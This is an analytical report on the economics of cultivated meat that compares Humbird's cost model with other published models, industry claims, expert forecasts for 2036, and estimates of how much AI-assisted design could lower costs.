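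Steel vessels account for less than half of the investment. Even within the $1.5 million bioreactor, the bare tank and stirrer account for only $330,000. The rest is for pipes, instruments, seals and polished surfaces, whose main purpose is to keep the bioreactor sterile. Some bacteria double in 20 minutes, so a single bacterium can overrun a tank of cells that double once a day. The total investment is about seven times the price of the bare equipment. GFI questions this ratio, pointing to a model that uses a ratio of two.

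### Why perfusion costs more

Perfusion washes out the ammonia, so the improved cell reaches 195 grams per litre before oxygen becomes the limit. The perfusion plant needs less than a third of the total tank volume to make the same amount of meat, but its cells cost more, at $51 per kilogram.

Perfusion costs more because of the filters that hold the cells back. The largest available filter can handle about 1,000 litres a day, so a pair can serve a tank of only 2,000 litres. The plant therefore needs 96 small tanks instead of 24 large ones, which is expensive because each tank needs its own pipes and instruments. The small tanks cost $83 million, compared with $34 million for the fed-batch tanks, and the perfusion equipment adds $89 million. Total investment doubles to $663 million. The plant also replaces 1,920 filter membranes a year at about $16,000 each. Perfusion adds about $11.30 in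 capital, maintenance and insurance and $3.70 in consumables, and small savings on nutrients reduce the total difference between the two processes to $14.50.

Perfusion doesn't make the wild-type cell economical either. In a small enough vessel, replacing the liquid fast enough can bring almost any cell to a high density, and Humbird cites an experiment that did this in 4 litres with up to six replacements a day. At 2,000 litres, the filters can replace the liquid only once a day. The wild-type cell then reaches 13 grams per litre, at a cost of $484 per kilogram.

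### What moves the total

Each row below changes the fed-batch model as described and keeps the other assumptions the same. The figures for free buildings and partial harvests come from subtracting the savings Humbird reports.

| Change | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| None | $37 |
| Soy hydrolysate replaces most amino acids | $21 to $22 |
| The industry makes 100 million tons a year | About $16 |
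| Wild-type metabolism | $237 |
| Wild-type metabolism with soy hydrolysate | $225 |
| Cells double every 48 hours | Roughly twice as much |
| Cells burn all their glucose completely, at any growth rate | Above $30 |
| Buildings cost nothing | About $34 |
| Operators harvest part of each tank and regrow the rest | $34 to $35 |

A hydrolysate is plant protein broken down into a cheap mixture of amino acids. Soybean meal costs about $0.33 per kilogram, and the enzyme to break it down adds $0.30. After accounting for losses, Humbird estimates $1.60 per kilogram of amino acids before processing costs, and he assumes a final price of $2. With hydrolysate, the macronutrient line drops from $19.08 to $3.39, most of which pays for the glutamine and tyrosine that soy can't supply in sufficient amounts.

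The saving is speculative. When Humbird wrote, cell culturists used hydrolysates only as supplements, and no hydrolysate could serve as the whole amino acid supply. Feeding enough hydrolysate to meet the cells' needs would also oversupply some amino acids, which would then build up in the tank. Humbird doesn't know whether this buildup would stop growth before ammonia or carbon dioxide did.

The $16 figure follows from the price curves. When production reaches 100 million tons a year, or nearly a third of the world's meat, amino acids and growth factors become so cheap that they add almost nothing to the total. Most of the remaining cost is capital, which doesn't get cheaper in the model as the industry grows, because a larger industry builds more identical plants.

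Slower growth is costly for two reasons. Cells that take 48 hours to double occupy the tank for twice as long. They also consume nutrients for twice as long per gram of growth, so they release about twice as much ammonia per gram and stop growing at about half the density. Each tank therefore makes roughly a quarter as much meat per year.

### The $25 threshold and "necessary but insufficient"

Humbird judges these costs against a target of $25 per kilogram of cells. He expects processing, packaging, distribution and profit to at least double that, making the supermarket price $50 or more. Shoppers pay that much for a premium cut, but this product would be mince or nuggets. He presents the target, which is far from price parity with conventional meat, as his own assertion about what ten million people might buy occasionally.

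Humbird concludes that an efficient metabolism and cheap hydrolysate are both "necessary but insufficient". The case for the metabolism is very strong, because without it the same investment produces 6% as much meat and the cost exceeds $200 even with hydrolysate. He says an analysis like this can be off by a factor of two but not by a factor of ten, and $237 is more than nine times the target.

The case for hydrolysate is weaker. With an error of up to 50% in either direction, the baseline could be anywhere from $18 to $55, which includes the target. The need for hydrolysate also depends on the size of the industry. By Humbird's price curves, an industry about four times as large could buy purified amino acids cheaply enough to bring the total to around $24. But that industry would first have to sell hundreds of thousands of tons at a higher price, so hydrolysate may still be necessary in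 practice for commercial reasons.

Either condition alone is certainly "insufficient." With both, the fed-batch plant gets below $25, while the perfusion plant stays at about $35. But the fed-batch figure leaves out failed batches, which would add less than a dollar at the drug industry's failure rate of about 2%. It also leaves out the research needed to create the improved cell, whose cost Humbird doesn't estimate. He also assumes operators earn $50,000 a year, less than he thinks people with those skills would accept.

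Humbird calls cheaper capital "a secondary condition at best", which is correct for a target of $25 per kilogram. But once hydrolysate lowers the cost to $21, capital and its upkeep make up more than half of it. Even if every nutrient and growth factor were free, cells from Humbird's fed-batch plant would cost about $14.60 per kilogram, of which $11.32 is for capital, maintenance and insurance. In *Cultured meat*, Dullaghan and Zhang put wholesale meat at $2.50 to $8 per kilogram.

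## Comparing cost models with each other and with real plants

Published estimates of the cost of cultivated meat run from $1.95 to $437,000 per kilogram of cells. Both extremes come from one 2020 model by Risner and colleagues at the University of California, Davis. They got the high figure by pricing the medium at what laboratories paid for it in 2019. For the low one, they assumed that nearly every technical problem had been solved, to see what it would take to match the price of beef, about $2. According to Dullaghan and Zhang's *Cultured meat*, they didn't consider the low figure realistic.

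In *TEA of cultivated meat* (2021), commissioned by GFI, Vergeer, Sinke and Odegard of the Dutch consultancy CE Delft used confidential data from sixteen companies and institutes to model a plant making 10,000 tons a year in 2030. Negulescu, Risner and colleagues modeled much larger tanks in *Techno-Economic Modelling and Assessment of Cultivated Meat*. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, reports the results of two more models. Garrison and colleagues (2022) estimated about $63 per kilogram, and Pasitka and colleagues (2024) estimated about $14 for chicken cells grown continuously. The chicken model came from Believer Meats, which is now bankrupt. The newest entry below is a rough calculation by Andrew Stout, a cultivated meat researcher at Tufts University, from The Unjournal's *Beliefs Elicitation Responses* (2026).

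| Model | Year | Funder or company | Production tank (litres) | Cell density (grams per litre) | Medium price per litre | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risner and colleagues | 2020 | A food innovation institute at UC Davis | 20,000 | 50 to 1,000 | $377 to $0.24 | $437,000 to $1.95 |
| Humbird | 2020 | Open Philanthropy | 20,000 | 110 | About $2.40 | $37 |
| Vergeer and colleagues | 2021 | GFI | 10,000, then 2,000 for maturing | 175 to 1,000 | About $540 to $0.10 | $22,423 to $5.66 |
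| Garrison and colleagues | 2022 | — | — | — | — | About $63 |
| Negulescu and colleagues | 2022 preprint, 2023 journal paper | US National Science Foundation, New Harvest | 42,000; 210,000; 260,000 | 100 | $1 | $30.40; $20.80; $13.00 |
| Pasitka and colleagues | 2024 | Believer Meats | — | 195 to 390 | $0.63 | About $14 |
| Stout | 2026 | — | — | 75 | $0.50 | $8 |

For Risner and Vergeer, the ranges run from the most expensive scenario to the cheapest, and the densities assume that a litre of cells weighs a kilogram. The litre prices for Humbird and Vergeer are their medium cost per kilogram divided by the litres used. Pasitka and colleagues report 1.3 × 10¹¹ cells per litre, which is 195 grams per litre at the typical cell mass of 1,500 picograms and 390 grams at the 3,000 picograms Humbird uses.

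Two models from 2026 are missing from the table. The Unjournal (2026) built an interactive model that repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random, but warns that AI generated most of the model and that it can't vouch for all the values. *Cultivating hope*, a forum post from June 2026, uses a simpler version and gives Pasitka's figures more weight than Humbird's, arguing that the best achievable process matters more than the average one. That weighting is reasonable if others can copy the process, but the lowest of several uncertain estimates is also the most likely to contain errors that make it too low.

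### The same nutrients at different prices

Humbird's cells need about 260 grams of amino acids per kilogram of meat, and Vergeer's lowest-cost medium supplies nearly the same amount, 250 grams. But Humbird assumes that amino acids cost an average of $73 per kilogram, while Vergeer assumes $0.93. This accounts for almost $19 of the difference between their estimated costs per kilogram of meat.

In Vergeer's model, three quarters of the amino acids come from a hydrolysate priced at $0.40 per kilogram on the trading site Alibaba. *Cultured meat* recounts that Joe Fassler, a journalist at The Counter, asked the seller about the product and learned that it was organic fertiliser. Using Humbird's assumed hydrolysate price of $2 instead would add only 30 cents per kilogram of meat. The price of the other quarter, which is purified amino acids, matters more, because Vergeer's 62.5 grams cost 16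 cents and would cost $4.56 at Humbird's average price.

Humbird's prices also seem too high. Dullaghan and Zhang found the amino acid glycine sold as a food supplement for $27 per kilogram, while Humbird's curve gave $87. In December 2025, GFI compared his prices with quotes from suppliers and found them two to ten times too high, according to The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary & Notes* (2026). If that holds for the whole mixture, Humbird's $37 falls to between $20 and $27, a range that includes his $25 target. Of all the corrections to his model, this one has the most direct evidence and changes the total the most.

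Humbird prices the growth factor TGF-β at about $19,000 to $24,000 per gram, far below the starting prices in Vergeer ($3.7 million to $5 million) and Risner ($80.9 million). Vergeer and colleagues then assume that large-scale production will make growth factors a thousand times cheaper. They also cut the cost of albumin and the other recombinant proteins, which engineered microbes or other host cells produce, by a factor of 500. They get this figure by assuming a fivefold reduction in the amount used and a hundredfold reduction in price. They attribute the lower price to "credible industry sources", so outsiders can't check it.

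### Working backwards from a price

Dullaghan and Zhang describe Humbird as asking what meat would cost if the industry grew to a certain size. Vergeer and colleagues instead imagined a competitive industry and asked what would have to change to get there. Starting from the cheapest current medium, they reduced the cost step by step:

| Step | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Cheapest current medium | $149 |
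| Cheaper growth factors | $116 |
| Fewer and cheaper recombinant proteins | $17.42 |
| Investors wait 30 years for their money instead of 4 | $7.74 |
| Four times the cell density | $6.52 |
| Production runs 25% shorter | $5.74 |
| Larger cells | $5.66 |

The density step would fill 70% of the tank with cells, far above the 25% at which Humbird expects the liquid to thicken. Adding the larger cells would leave no room for medium. Dullaghan and Zhang pointed out this error to CE Delft, but the error barely affects the result because the two steps together save only $1.30.

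The financing step lowers the estimated cost by almost $10 per kilogram. Vergeer and colleagues divide the $450 million investment by 30 years, which gives $15 million a year, or $1.50 per kilogram, and amounts to an interest-free loan. At the 7.5% return Humbird assumes, repayment over 30 years would cost $3.80 per kilogram, and the total cost of the meat would be about $10 per kilogram. With Humbird's ten-year term as well, the total would be nearly $13. Vergeer and colleagues argue that governments, or investors who care about animals or the climate, might accept a lower return. They may be right, but the $1.50 figure then depends on a forecast about donors and subsidies.

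Working backwards can show which conditions would be sufficient, but a low cost estimate isn't evidence that anyone will meet them. Reading the models left Zhang broadly pessimistic about cultivated meat, while Dullaghan preferred to stay agnostic. Dullaghan attributes much of the disagreement to the choice of precedent. Humbird and Risner seem to be thinking of industries like biofuels, where technical limits kept costs high, while CE Delft's view is closer to what happened with solar panels, where sustained investment overcame such limits.

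### What larger tanks buy

Negulescu and colleagues used the same cell density and medium for all three of their tank sizes. Their modelled industry uses 1.03 billion litres of medium to make 100 million kilograms of meat, so medium costs $10.30 per kilogram of meat in every case. The drop in total cost from $30.40 to $13.00 per kilogram therefore comes almost entirely from the plant. With the smallest tanks, the meat would still cost about $20 per kilogram even if the medium were free.

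The $13 figure is for an airlift reactor, in which rising bubbles circulate the liquid without a stirrer. Negulescu and colleagues took the reactor's price from a 1997 publication that lists a 190,000-litre airlift vessel at $174,300, and adjusted it for size and inflation. Their starting price for a stirred tank about a tenth as large is $300,000. An industry of airlift plants would need $1.4 billion of investment, compared with $5.8 billion for large stirred tanks. The most attractive result in their study therefore depends heavily on one old price. A thesis version of the model, *Techno-Economic Analysis of Large-Scale Cultivated Meat Production*, puts all three costs about a dollar higher.

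Negulescu and colleagues calculate that their tanks can supply enough oxygen for 100 grams of cells per litre, but in Humbird's analysis carbon dioxide is the tighter limit and restricts a 200,000-litre tank to about 70 grams per litre. Quorn grows fungus for its meat substitute in 155,000-litre airlift reactors, but fungal cells have rigid walls, which animal cells lack. The argument for growing animal cells in such vessels relies on a computer simulation of a 300,000-litre reactor.

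The models also define the product differently, which makes them harder to compare. In Negulescu's model, cells spend ten days in the production tanks maturing into muscle, fat and connective tissue, while in Vergeer's they spend ten days on scaffolds in separate tanks. Humbird's model leaves this stage out. This extra stage helps explain why Vergeer's supposedly cheaper food-grade plant needs an investment of $45 per kilogram of yearly capacity, almost the same as Humbird's $48.

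### GFI's objections to Humbird

Some of GFI's technical objections would hardly change Humbird's result even if they were right. GFI argues, for example, that growth factors could become a thousand times cheaper within five years if they were grown in plants, but growth factors account for only $3.13 of Humbird's $37 estimate. GFI also cites a patent in which engineered cells lowered ammonia by up to 20%, but Humbird already assumes a 94% cut for the improved cell.

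GFI's objection to Humbird's high ratio of total investment to bare equipment cost matters more. GFI compares it with a ratio of two from Risner and colleagues, but acknowledges that they call two probably too low and consider three to five more appropriate. A ratio of four would lower Humbird's estimated cost by about $4.50 per kilogram.

GFI also objects that Humbird considers only free-floating single cells. Cells might grow in clumps, or on small edible beads that stay in the product. If beads protect cells from bursting bubbles, operators could blow gas through the tank faster, which would raise both the oxygen and the carbon dioxide limits. That would change the model more than cheaper growth factors would, though GFI's evidence for it again comes mostly from simulations. Another suggestion is to add oxygen-carrying proteins, since blood carries about 45 times as much oxygen as medium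 does. This would help less, because oxygen isn't the limiting factor in Humbird's fed-batch tank.

A different objection concerns the price target. GFI estimates that 100,000 tons would be only 1.7% of the world market for high-end meat and seafood, so the industry could reach that size by selling expensive products. This weakens Humbird's use of $25 as the threshold for success, though it doesn't lower his cost estimate.

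The closest thing to a public reply is an unsigned comment under *Cultured meat*, evidently by Humbird because the commenter refers to "my perfusion analysis". It answers a former drug-industry worker who proposed growing cells in disposable plastic bags. The bags arrive sterile, so a plant might not need expensive clean rooms. The commenter explains that manufacturers sterilise the bags with gamma rays, which penetrate about 30 centimetres. This limits the stirrer inside a folded bag to about 50 centimetres across, and so the bag to about 2,000 litres. Large bags also need a steel shell and a lot of manual work. The commenter adds that perfusion filters contribute about $10 of the $50 per kilogram, so even free filters would leave the cost well above $25.

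The former drug-industry worker answered that nobody has had much reason to find another way of sterilising large bags, because drug companies are content with steel above 2,000 litres. GFI makes the same argument about drug-making cells.

### Why a price per litre misleads

Since 2021, companies have announced media much cheaper than the one in Humbird's model, which works out at roughly $2.40 per litre. Pasitka and colleagues used one at $0.63 per litre, the British pet-food company Meatly has announced one at 22 pence, and the American company Clever Carnivore one at $0.07.

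The cost of medium in a kilogram of meat is

price per litre × litres used per kilogram

and the second factor varies a lot. Vergeer's companies reported needing between 8 and 42 litres. An anonymous industry participant in The Unjournal's forecasting exercise gave about 20 as a known figure.

| Medium | 8 litres per kilogram | 20 litres | 42 litres |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.63 per litre | $5.04 | $12.60 | $26.46 |
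| 22 pence per litre | £1.76 | £4.40 | £9.24 |
| $0.07 per litre | $0.56 | $1.40 | $2.94 |

At $0.63 per litre, a total cost of $13.67 per kilogram is possible only if the process uses fewer than 22 litres for each kilogram, even if everything else is free.

The price per litre of medium and the volume needed also depend on each other. Diluting a medium makes each litre cheaper, but the cells still need the same amount of food. Suppose a kilogram of cells needs 250 grams of amino acids at $2 per kilogram, the price of Humbird's hydrolysate. Those amino acids cost $0.50 however much water they are dissolved in, so if the medium sells for $0.07 per litre, it would take at least seven litres to supply them. With purified amino acids at a tenth of Humbird's average price, it would take at least 26 litres.

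Stout's calculation underestimates how much medium each kilogram of cells requires. In his process, a tank reaches 75 grams of cells per litre, and every day for a month operators draw off half the contents and replace them with fresh medium at $0.50 per litre. They lose 10% of the cells at harvest, so each litre yields 67.5 grams. A kilogram therefore takes 14.8 litres of medium, which cost $7.40. Stout gets $3.80 because the formula counts a full tank of cells every day, although operators remove only half. He then doubles the medium cost to cover equipment and processing, which gives about $8 per kilogram. With the corrected volume, the same doubling gives about $15.

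The investment firm Lever VC may be right that cells now cost $10 to $15 per kilogram, but its comparisons with Humbird's model don't support that claim. In a 2025 report quoted by The Unjournal, Lever VC says that companies' media are 10 to 30 times cheaper than Humbird thought possible, and that most cost $1 per litre or less. A $1 medium is only 2.4 times cheaper than the $2.40 per litre implied by Humbird's model. Lever VC also says that companies reach 60 to 90 grams of cells per litre, compared with a maximum of 60 in Humbird's projections, but his fed-batch model reaches 110.

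### Cheap tanks and failed batches

Equipment claims raise the same problem of units. Lever VC reports that the Australian company Vow built a 20,000-litre tank for well under $1 million, 80% below the usual price. Humbird's model puts an installed tank of that size at $1.5 million, so the saving relative to his model is less than 80%. The production tanks also account for only $34 million of the $178 million direct cost of his fed-batch plant, and if they were free, the cost of the meat would fall by about $2.20 per kilogram.

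Meatly has announced a bioreactor that costs £12,500. Comparing it with Vow's tank requires knowing each one's price per litre of capacity, how many kilograms of cells each litre yields in a year, and how often a batch spoils.

The dispute over food-grade and pharmaceutical-grade plants is mainly about spoilage. Humbird argues that animal cells need drug-industry standards of sterility. Risner, Vergeer and Negulescu assume that food-grade equipment is enough, without trying to prove it. The tanks themselves cost about the same. Negulescu puts a food-grade tank at $300,000, and Humbird puts a bare tank and stirrer at $330,000. Most of the cost difference comes from the fittings and buildings.

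The Unjournal cites a 2024 survey in which cultivated meat companies lost 11.2% of their batches to microbial contamination, and 19.5% at commercial scale. Drug companies lose about 3.2% at commercial plants. If a failed batch costs as much as a good one, a 19.5% failure rate raises Humbird's cost estimate from $37 to about $46. Even if tanks were free, the savings would disappear once those tanks caused an extra 6% of batches to fail. Young companies may be inexperienced, and their failure rates could fall quickly.

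### Forecasts for 2036

In May 2026, The Unjournal brought together 24 researchers, engineers and company staff for an online workshop on costs. It asked them to forecast the average cost of producing a kilogram of cultivated chicken cells in 2036. Eight gave a figure:

| Forecaster | Forecast | 80% interval | Of which medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stefano Lattanzi, Bruno Cell | $100 | $80 to $200 | $14 |
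| Claire Bomkamp, GFI | $60 | $30 to $90 | $28 |
| Zhuoran Du, University of New South Wales | $50 | $30 to $80 | — |
| Elliot Swartz, GFI | $25 | $18 to $40 | $9 |
| Anonymous, industry | $20 | $15 to $30 | $6 |
| Matt McNulty, Tufts University | $10 | $2 to $100 | — |
| Andrew Stout, Tufts University | $8 | $4 to $12 | $4 |
| Anonymous | $1 | — | — |

The median is $22.50, but eight volunteers are a weak basis for a consensus, and McNulty attributes the $10 estimate largely to "vibes". The disagreements are more informative. Lattanzi's and Swartz's estimates differ by $75 and their intervals don't overlap, but their figures for medium, including growth factors, differ by only $5. Almost all of the gap comes from production plants, processing and, for Lattanzi, scaffolds. Bomkamp and Swartz, scientists at the same institute, also differ by $35.

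The forecasters disagree even more about how much meat a tank can make. Swartz expects 2.25 kilograms per cubic metre of tank per day, Lattanzi expects 3, and Stout expects 37.5. Humbird's fed-batch plant makes about 39, calculated from its output and tank volume. If Swartz is right, Humbird's model overestimates productivity by a factor of 17, even though enthusiasts regard the model as too pessimistic. At Humbird's plant prices, Swartz's productivity would raise the capital charge from $7 to about $120 per kilogram. Swartz's total of $25 therefore requires far cheaper plants, unless the forecasters understood the question differently.

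The Unjournal's summary of the workshop, drafted with AI assistance, lists other disputes. One is whether hydrolysates can replace purified amino acids. Aleksandra Fuchs, a bioprocess engineer in Graz, presented a project that aims to replace all or nearly all of them, and put the cost of medium at $1 per kilogram of cells. Swartz and Bomkamp expect manufacturers to keep using some purified amino acids, partly because hydrolysates vary from batch to batch. Another dispute is whether gene-edited cells that need no added growth factors will be ready for commercial use by the early 2030s. Most published models leave such cells out.

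In an earlier study, Rethink Priorities' *Forecasts estimate limited cultured meat production through 2050* (2022), the combined forecasts gave a 22% chance that the industry would make more than 100,000 tons a year by 2036, and a 46% chance by 2051. Humbird's model assumes this level of output. Two evaluators in The Unjournal's *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* thought that some of the study's choices had biased it towards pessimism, and that the outlook had changed since.

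### Upside's launch

In November 2026, Upside Foods launched its chicken from a plant with tanks of more than 20,000 litres. This is good evidence that a company can grow animal cells for food in tanks of the size Humbird modelled. The plant's stated capacity is a million pounds (about 450,000 kilograms) a year, about a fifteenth of the capacity of one of Humbird's fed-batch plants.

The launch is much weaker evidence about cost, because the chicken is a blend and its cost can be very different from the cost of the cells in it. If half of a product is plant material at $3 per kilogram and the whole product costs $14 per kilogram, the cells cost $25 per kilogram.

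A restaurant price is even less informative. The Korean fried chicken that VegNews reported on sells for $19. If a portion contains 150 grams of the product and half of that is cells, the cells would cost about $1 at Pasitka's estimate and $7.50 at Lattanzi's. A restaurant could charge $19 in either case. Upside could also sell at a loss to build a market.

You also can't tell from a stated capacity how productive the tanks are. Two 20,000-litre tanks could make more than a million pounds of cells a year at the productivity in Humbird's model, but making a million pounds would take 28 of them at the productivity Swartz expects for 2036.

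## Sorting the obstacles by what would remove them

The cost models set out the conditions for cheap cultivated meat. We can sort the obstacles to meeting them by asking whether each would vanish, shrink or remain if a perfect plan arrived today while laboratories, factories, laws and funding stayed the same. The plan contains everything the best possible thinker could work out from existing data. It excludes the results of experiments nobody has run, because getting those results requires growing cells, not just reasoning.

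| Obstacle | With a perfect plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cell metabolism | Shrinks a lot | The plan can name the genes to edit, but a laboratory has to make the cells and see whether they thrive |
| Hydrolysate medium | Shrinks a lot | A calculation can match plant proteins to the cells' needs, but only a culture shows whether cells grow on them |
| Growth factors | Shrinks a lot | Cells may be able to make their own, which again takes editing and testing |
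| Tank size | Shrinks a little | Simulations can identify safety margins that are too strict, but carbon dioxide still has to leave the tank |
| Sterility | Shrinks | Better layouts and procedures prevent some failures, but seals still leak and people still make mistakes |
| Structured products | Shrinks | The plan can specify a scaffold, but someone has to make it, and the cells need time to mature |
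| Plant cost | Shrinks | A simpler design needs less equipment, but the company still pays for steel, builders and interest |
| Approval | Shrinks a little | Applications improve, but agencies keep the same staff and legal duties, and bans stay in force |
| Demand | Mostly remains | Taste and price can improve, but many objections concern neither |

All nine obstacles would remain, but smaller tasks within them would disappear, such as choosing which media to test, laying out a plant or checking an application for gaps.

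### The biological obstacles

Cell metabolism offers the best example of what an idea can do. Researchers had tried to stop the drug industry's CHO cells from making lactate by disabling lactate dehydrogenase, the enzyme that produces it, but the cells couldn't live without the enzyme. Hooman Hefzi, then a student, mapped the cells' chemical pathways and proposed switching off five genes at once, according to Sciencenews.dk's *Scientists tackle a key problem in drug manufacturing*. In *Multiplex genome editing eliminates lactate production without impacting growth rate*, Hefzi, Martínez-Monge and colleagues (2025) report that the edited cells make almost no lactate and grow as fast as before. A good enough AI might have had the idea years earlier, but someone would still have had to edit the cells to find out whether it worked.

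Eliminating lactate alone wouldn't let Humbird's wild-type cells grow past 7 grams per litre, because ammonia would still stop them there. The cells release almost seven molecules of lactate for each molecule of ammonia, so when ammonia reaches his limit of 5 millimoles per litre, lactate is at about 34, still below the 50 at which he expects it to slow growth. *Multiplex genome editing to eliminate the Warburg effect and attenuate ammonia production*, a conference presentation by Hefzi, Karottki and colleagues (2025), targets both wastes.

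Humbird has already done part of the analysis for hydrolysates by matching soy's amino acids to the cells' needs. His equations imply that the cells would leave about 40% of the soy material unused. An AI could repeat this calculation for every crop, including the potato protein that GFI suggests, but finding out whether cells tolerate the unused material would require laboratory experiments.

Eliminating the cost of growth factors would save less than their reputation suggests. The four in Humbird's model cost $3.13 per kilogram of cells. Based on his doses and price curve, that splits into roughly $1.17 for insulin, $1.08 for transferrin, 56 cents for fibroblast growth factor and 33 cents for TGF-β. In *Engineered autocrine signaling eliminates muscle cell FGF2 requirements for cultured meat production*, Stout, Zhang and colleagues (2023) engineered cattle muscle cells to make their own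 FGF2, a fibroblast growth factor, and the cells kept dividing in a medium without it. Removing FGF2 from the medium would save about 56 cents per kilogram in Humbird's model, but far more at laboratory prices.

The engineered cells were also less able to mature into muscle. This is consistent with *Stem Cells for Cultured Meat*, which explains that FGF2 keeps muscle stem cells dividing and holds back their maturation. The team made the gene switchable, which may help. The drawback also matters less for nuggets than for steaks.

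### The obstacles outside the cell

Better monitoring solves only part of the sterility problem. It can catch contamination early, which frees the tank sooner but doesn't save the meat. If a single bacterium weighing one picogram got into Humbird's tank and doubled every 20 minutes, its descendants would outweigh the 1,850 kilograms of animal cells after about 61 doublings, provided food and oxygen lasted. That would take about 20 hours, less than half the length of a batch. Preventing contamination depends on equipment and on the people who run it.

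Although plants are a physical bottleneck, better engineering ideas can lower their cost. Moulange and McAuliffe attribute the cheap tanks at Meatly and Vow to decisions about materials and sterilisation methods, and an AI could come up with more ideas like these. The company would still have to raise money and build the plant.

The terms of regulatory approval work against rapid improvement. Moulange and McAuliffe note that regulators typically approve a single novel food product made under specified conditions. A company that later changes its cell line, medium or process may have to submit a new or amended application. If AI produced a better cell line every month, the company would have to choose between selling an outdated product and going back to the regulator.

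On consumer demand, Moulange and McAuliffe cite a 2024 GFI survey that asked Americans who were unlikely to try cultivated meat for their reasons. The most common were that they preferred conventional meat (37%), didn't consider cultivated meat natural (36%), wanted to help farmers (26%) and expected to dislike its taste or texture (25%). A perfect recipe would fix taste and texture and may win over some who prefer conventional meat, but it wouldn't address the concern for farmers. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) adds safety, halal compliance and consumer trust to these hurdles.

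Surveys are weak evidence of what people will buy, in either direction. Moulange and McAuliffe cite a study in which 59% of hypothetical meal choices were meat-free, compared with 36% of actual sales. Conventional meat producers can also use AI to cut costs, which would make price parity harder to reach.

### What the test leaves of the $37

Better design could reduce two items in Humbird's estimate of $37 per kilogram. Soy hydrolysate would save almost $16 on amino acids, and growth factors cost another $3. The savings would be at most about $19, or 51% of the total. That figure assumes that the hydrolysate works and that growth factors become free, and nobody can establish either without experiments.

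Of the remaining $18, more than $11 pays for the plant and its upkeep, and the rest pays for running it and buying the other nutrients. A better plant design could also lower some of these costs, but only once someone has built the plant.

The 51% doesn't show that better reasoning could at most double the speed of progress, because it is a share of cost and the p in Amdahl's law has to be a share of time. Waiting for approval can take years, but the $37 doesn't include it. An interest-free loan would take about $2.20 off the capital charge without making the plant open any sooner.

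The share of cost that design could remove also depends on the starting point. The $37 estimate is already based on an efficient cell that nobody has demonstrated. From the wild-type cell's $237, design could in principle remove about $219, or 92%. Amdahl's law would then cap the cost reduction at 13-fold instead of 2-fold, although the work left to do is the same in both cases.

### How Rethink Priorities rated AI's help

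In a June 2026 report for Rethink Priorities, Moulange and McAuliffe rate what AI could do about each of the industry's bottlenecks over roughly five years.

| Bottleneck | Solving itself without AI? | Is AI already helping? | Could AI help within five years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing cells and media | Some progress | Partially | Yes |
| Making the science work at scale | Some progress | Partially | Yes |
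| Matching the taste and texture of meat | Some progress | No | Yes |
| Producing profitably at scale | Some progress | Partially | Partially |
| Cost of infrastructure | Some progress | No | Unclear, leaning no |
| Regulatory capacity and timelines | No | Partially | Partially |
| Political bans | No | No | Leaning no |
| Consumer perception | No | No | Unclear |
| Capital and funding | No | No | Unclear, leaning no |

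They based these ratings on academic literature, industry reports and news, a conference, interviews with five researchers and industry experts, and existing cost models. Specialists also reviewed a draft. They didn't search the literature systematically, and they say some ratings rest on judgement. A "No" for current help in the table may mean only that they found no public example, since company employees were reluctant to discuss their use of AI.

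The "Yes" ratings are for what AI could do with data that the industry mostly lacks. The rating for taste and texture looks the least secure. Moulange and McAuliffe found no cultivated meat company using AI for this purpose, and cite a critic who doubts that AI will be able to predict how food tastes to people.

All the ratings assume that artificial general intelligence doesn't arrive within the five-year period. Moulange and McAuliffe chose such a short period partly because longer forecasts include a non-trivial chance of AI that transforms the economy. Their ratings therefore assume only better tools for today's scientists, which is a weaker assumption than vastly better reasoning.

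With a stronger AI, the rating for infrastructure is the most likely to improve. Moulange and McAuliffe think the core problem there is a shortage of engineering insight and capital, and AI could supply the insight. The rating for bans should change least. They attribute bans to the economic interests of meat producers and to cultural politics, and supporters and opponents of bans can both use AI to campaign.

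### If the science is already good enough

In his September 2026 essay, Friedrich rejects the idea that cultivated meat is waiting for a scientific breakthrough. He argues that if it never reaches price parity, the industry will have failed "at execution". The obstacles he names are state bans, slow approvals and a lack of capital for plants. The lack of capital forced some companies to cut research, which made their problems worse.

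Much of Friedrich's evidence comes from companies. The Dutch company Mosa Meat says it has cut its costs by a factor of 100,000, which he converts to about €8 a pound, or €18 per kilogram. Wildtype, which makes cultivated salmon, spends less than $10 a pound on inputs, and its co-founder Justin Kolbeck says the finished product is expensive only because manufacturing volume is low. Zak Weston of the nonprofit Food System Innovations has reviewed cost models from five companies and says they show that, with commercial-scale plants, the companies could match or beat the cost of animal meat using today's cells and media.

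Weston's statement is the most important of these, because it covers the full cost of production at several companies. It is also hard to check, since Friedrich doesn't name the companies or give their assumptions, and companies seeking investors have a reason to choose favourable assumptions. The Mosa figure has another problem, because Friedrich's conversion starts from the total spent on the 2013 burger, including wages. Even if €18 per kilogram is right, it is more than twice the top of Dullaghan and Zhang's range for wholesale meat.

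Others in the trade share part of Friedrich's view. Ataman (2026), in *Why next gen alt protein startups will be built on access*, describes the scientific breakthroughs as increasingly credible and the business as the real challenge. The Financial Times, quoted by The Week, blames slow regulation, sceptical consumers, high costs and the difficulty of moving from the laboratory to industrial production. The last two are at least partly technical. Friedrich's claims about approvals and capital seem well supported, but he hasn't shown that the remaining technical work is small, particularly for a product as cheap as chicken.

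If he is right, better reasoning would save less time. If thinking fills 60% of the time left before a commercial plant opens, making it instant would speed up the work by a factor of 2.5. If the science is nearly finished and thinking fills only 10%, the factor is about 1.1. Cultivated meat may well arrive earlier in the second case, but AI would contribute little to that. It is therefore inconsistent to believe that the science is done and also expect AI to "solve cultivated meat" by doing more science.

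### Going around a limit

Sorting obstacles this way may underrate intelligence, because clever people often find ways to avoid a limit. The carbon dioxide problem Humbird describes, for example, arises in tanks that rely on bubbles, and an engineer could build a reactor without bubbles.

One existing reactor of this kind is the hollow-fibre bioreactor, in which cells grow on one side of thin porous tubes while medium flows along the other. *Perfusion development and its potential for cell therapy manufacturing with adherent cells*, a 2026 review, reports that the cells experience very little shear. Nutrients and wastes pass through the pores, but growth factors are too large to do so and stay with the cells, so operators can circulate a cheap medium without them. This single design change therefore reduces bubble damage, waste build-up and the loss of growth factors.

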